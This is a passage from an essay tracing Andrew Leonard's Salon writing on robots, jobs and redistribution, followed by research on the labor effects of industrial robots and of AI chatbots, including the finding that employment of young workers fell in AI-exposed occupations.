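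Ford wanted something close to a guaranteed minimum income, with extra rewards for education, and Acemoglu wanted much more spending on schools and training. Leonard thought the political obstacles to such plans were immense, but he ended the article by predicting that "redistribution will happen" and that the struggling majority would force it in the long run.

In his farewell to Salon the following year, Leonard wrote more personally about how he had changed. Geek culture had once "fascinated and seduced" him, but Silicon Valley's arrogance now repelled him. He also warned against oversimplifying this change. He had just spent a year mocking the greed of internet companies when Salon announced during the dot-com boom that it was going public, and even in the 2013 article he called the technology of the previous 30 years breathtaking.

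### "Distributed by whom?"

Leonard returned to the subject on 31 March 2014, eight months after predicting redistribution, in *A surprising new warning on robots and jobs*. He was responding to a special report on robots in the Economist, which warned that they might destroy more jobs than they created. He noted that the magazine hedged this warning heavily and also mentioned globalization and the arrival of women in the workforce as pressures on jobs. But he thought it significant that the Economist had raised the possibility at all, because it was a famous defender of free markets and rarely questioned innovation.

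The report quoted Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist, as saying that economists used to rely on the compensation argument, but that many had recently come to take the danger to jobs over the short to medium term far more seriously. The Economist also cited the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who warned of "great problems for moderately skilled workers in the coming decades". Leonard offered no new measurements, and his case that it was "time to get worried" depends largely on the fact that well-informed people were worried.

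Leonard ended by responding to The Economist's suggestion that society might distribute the gains from higher productivity so that people could work less and do other things. "Wouldn't that be nice!" he wrote. "The real question is: distributed by whom?" He thought the benefits were unlikely to spread widely without strong political leadership, and saw little evidence that any government knew what to do.

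The question is a good one because the promise of leisure, unlike the compensation argument, depends on someone arranging to share the gains. Under the compensation argument, displaced workers get their share through wages from new jobs. If robots do all the work, there are no new jobs and no wages. The income goes to the robots' owners, and everyone else needs either a share in the robots or a payment from the owners.

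One reply is that working hours in rich countries fell a great deal between the late nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth, partly because workers earned more per hour and could afford to work less. No government handed out that leisure, although unions and laws on working hours helped. But those workers could bargain because employers needed them, and the Economist was imagining a world in which employers might not need workers.

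Leonard had sounded surer in 2013, when he wrote that redistribution would happen. The two articles are compatible, since voters can demand a policy that governments are unable to design, but the later one is closer to his 2006 complaint about a lack of political will.

### What robots did to local jobs

Acemoglu later helped to measure what Leonard had asked him about. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), he and Pascual Restrepo studied industrial robots, such as the arms that weld cars, in 722 local labor markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from the industries it had specialized in before robots spread and how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe. An area full of car plants counted as highly exposed, however many robots its own firms later bought. They used this measure instead of comparing places with many robots and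 places with few because a local boom or slump might affect both hiring and robot purchases.

The exposed areas did worse, losing about 6.6 jobs for each additional robot. The nationwide loss was about 3.3 jobs per robot, because robots made goods cheaper, which benefited people elsewhere. The compensation argument therefore held for about half of the jobs. Nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

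That harm is real but small. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, which implies a loss of roughly 400,000 jobs in more than a decade. That cannot explain why unemployment doubled in two years, and the data stop before the crash. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found less harm in *Robots at Work* (2018), which covers 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots raised productivity and had no significant effect on total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it fell. Both studies support Leonard's worry about who gains from machines more than the fear that work would run out.

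### AI and office jobs

Industrial robots mostly affected factories, while the AI systems that spread after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could write, program and answer customers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, whose warning Leonard had cited in 2014, and his colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to look for effects on employment. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

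Employment also fell among young software developers, by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. In 2013 Leonard had named software developers among the people for whom there would "always be a place". Like most of the economists he spoke to, he had expected skilled workers to be safe and those in the middle to suffer.

Other researchers found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had saved users about 3% of their time on average but had not measurably changed earnings or hours in any of the occupations. The data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The Yale Budget Lab, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), compared how quickly the mix of American jobs was changing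 with how quickly it had changed when earlier technologies arrived. It was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the change had begun before ChatGPT.

These results contradict the ADP study less than they seem to. Workers under 25 are a small part of the labor force, so they can have a hard time without changing the national figures much. The Danish surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, and AI has become far more capable since then.

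The fall among young workers may also have causes other than AI. Employment of young developers peaked in late 2022, before companies could have reorganized their work around ChatGPT. Interest rates had risen sharply that year, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Some of the jobs may also have gone abroad, which American payroll records would not show.
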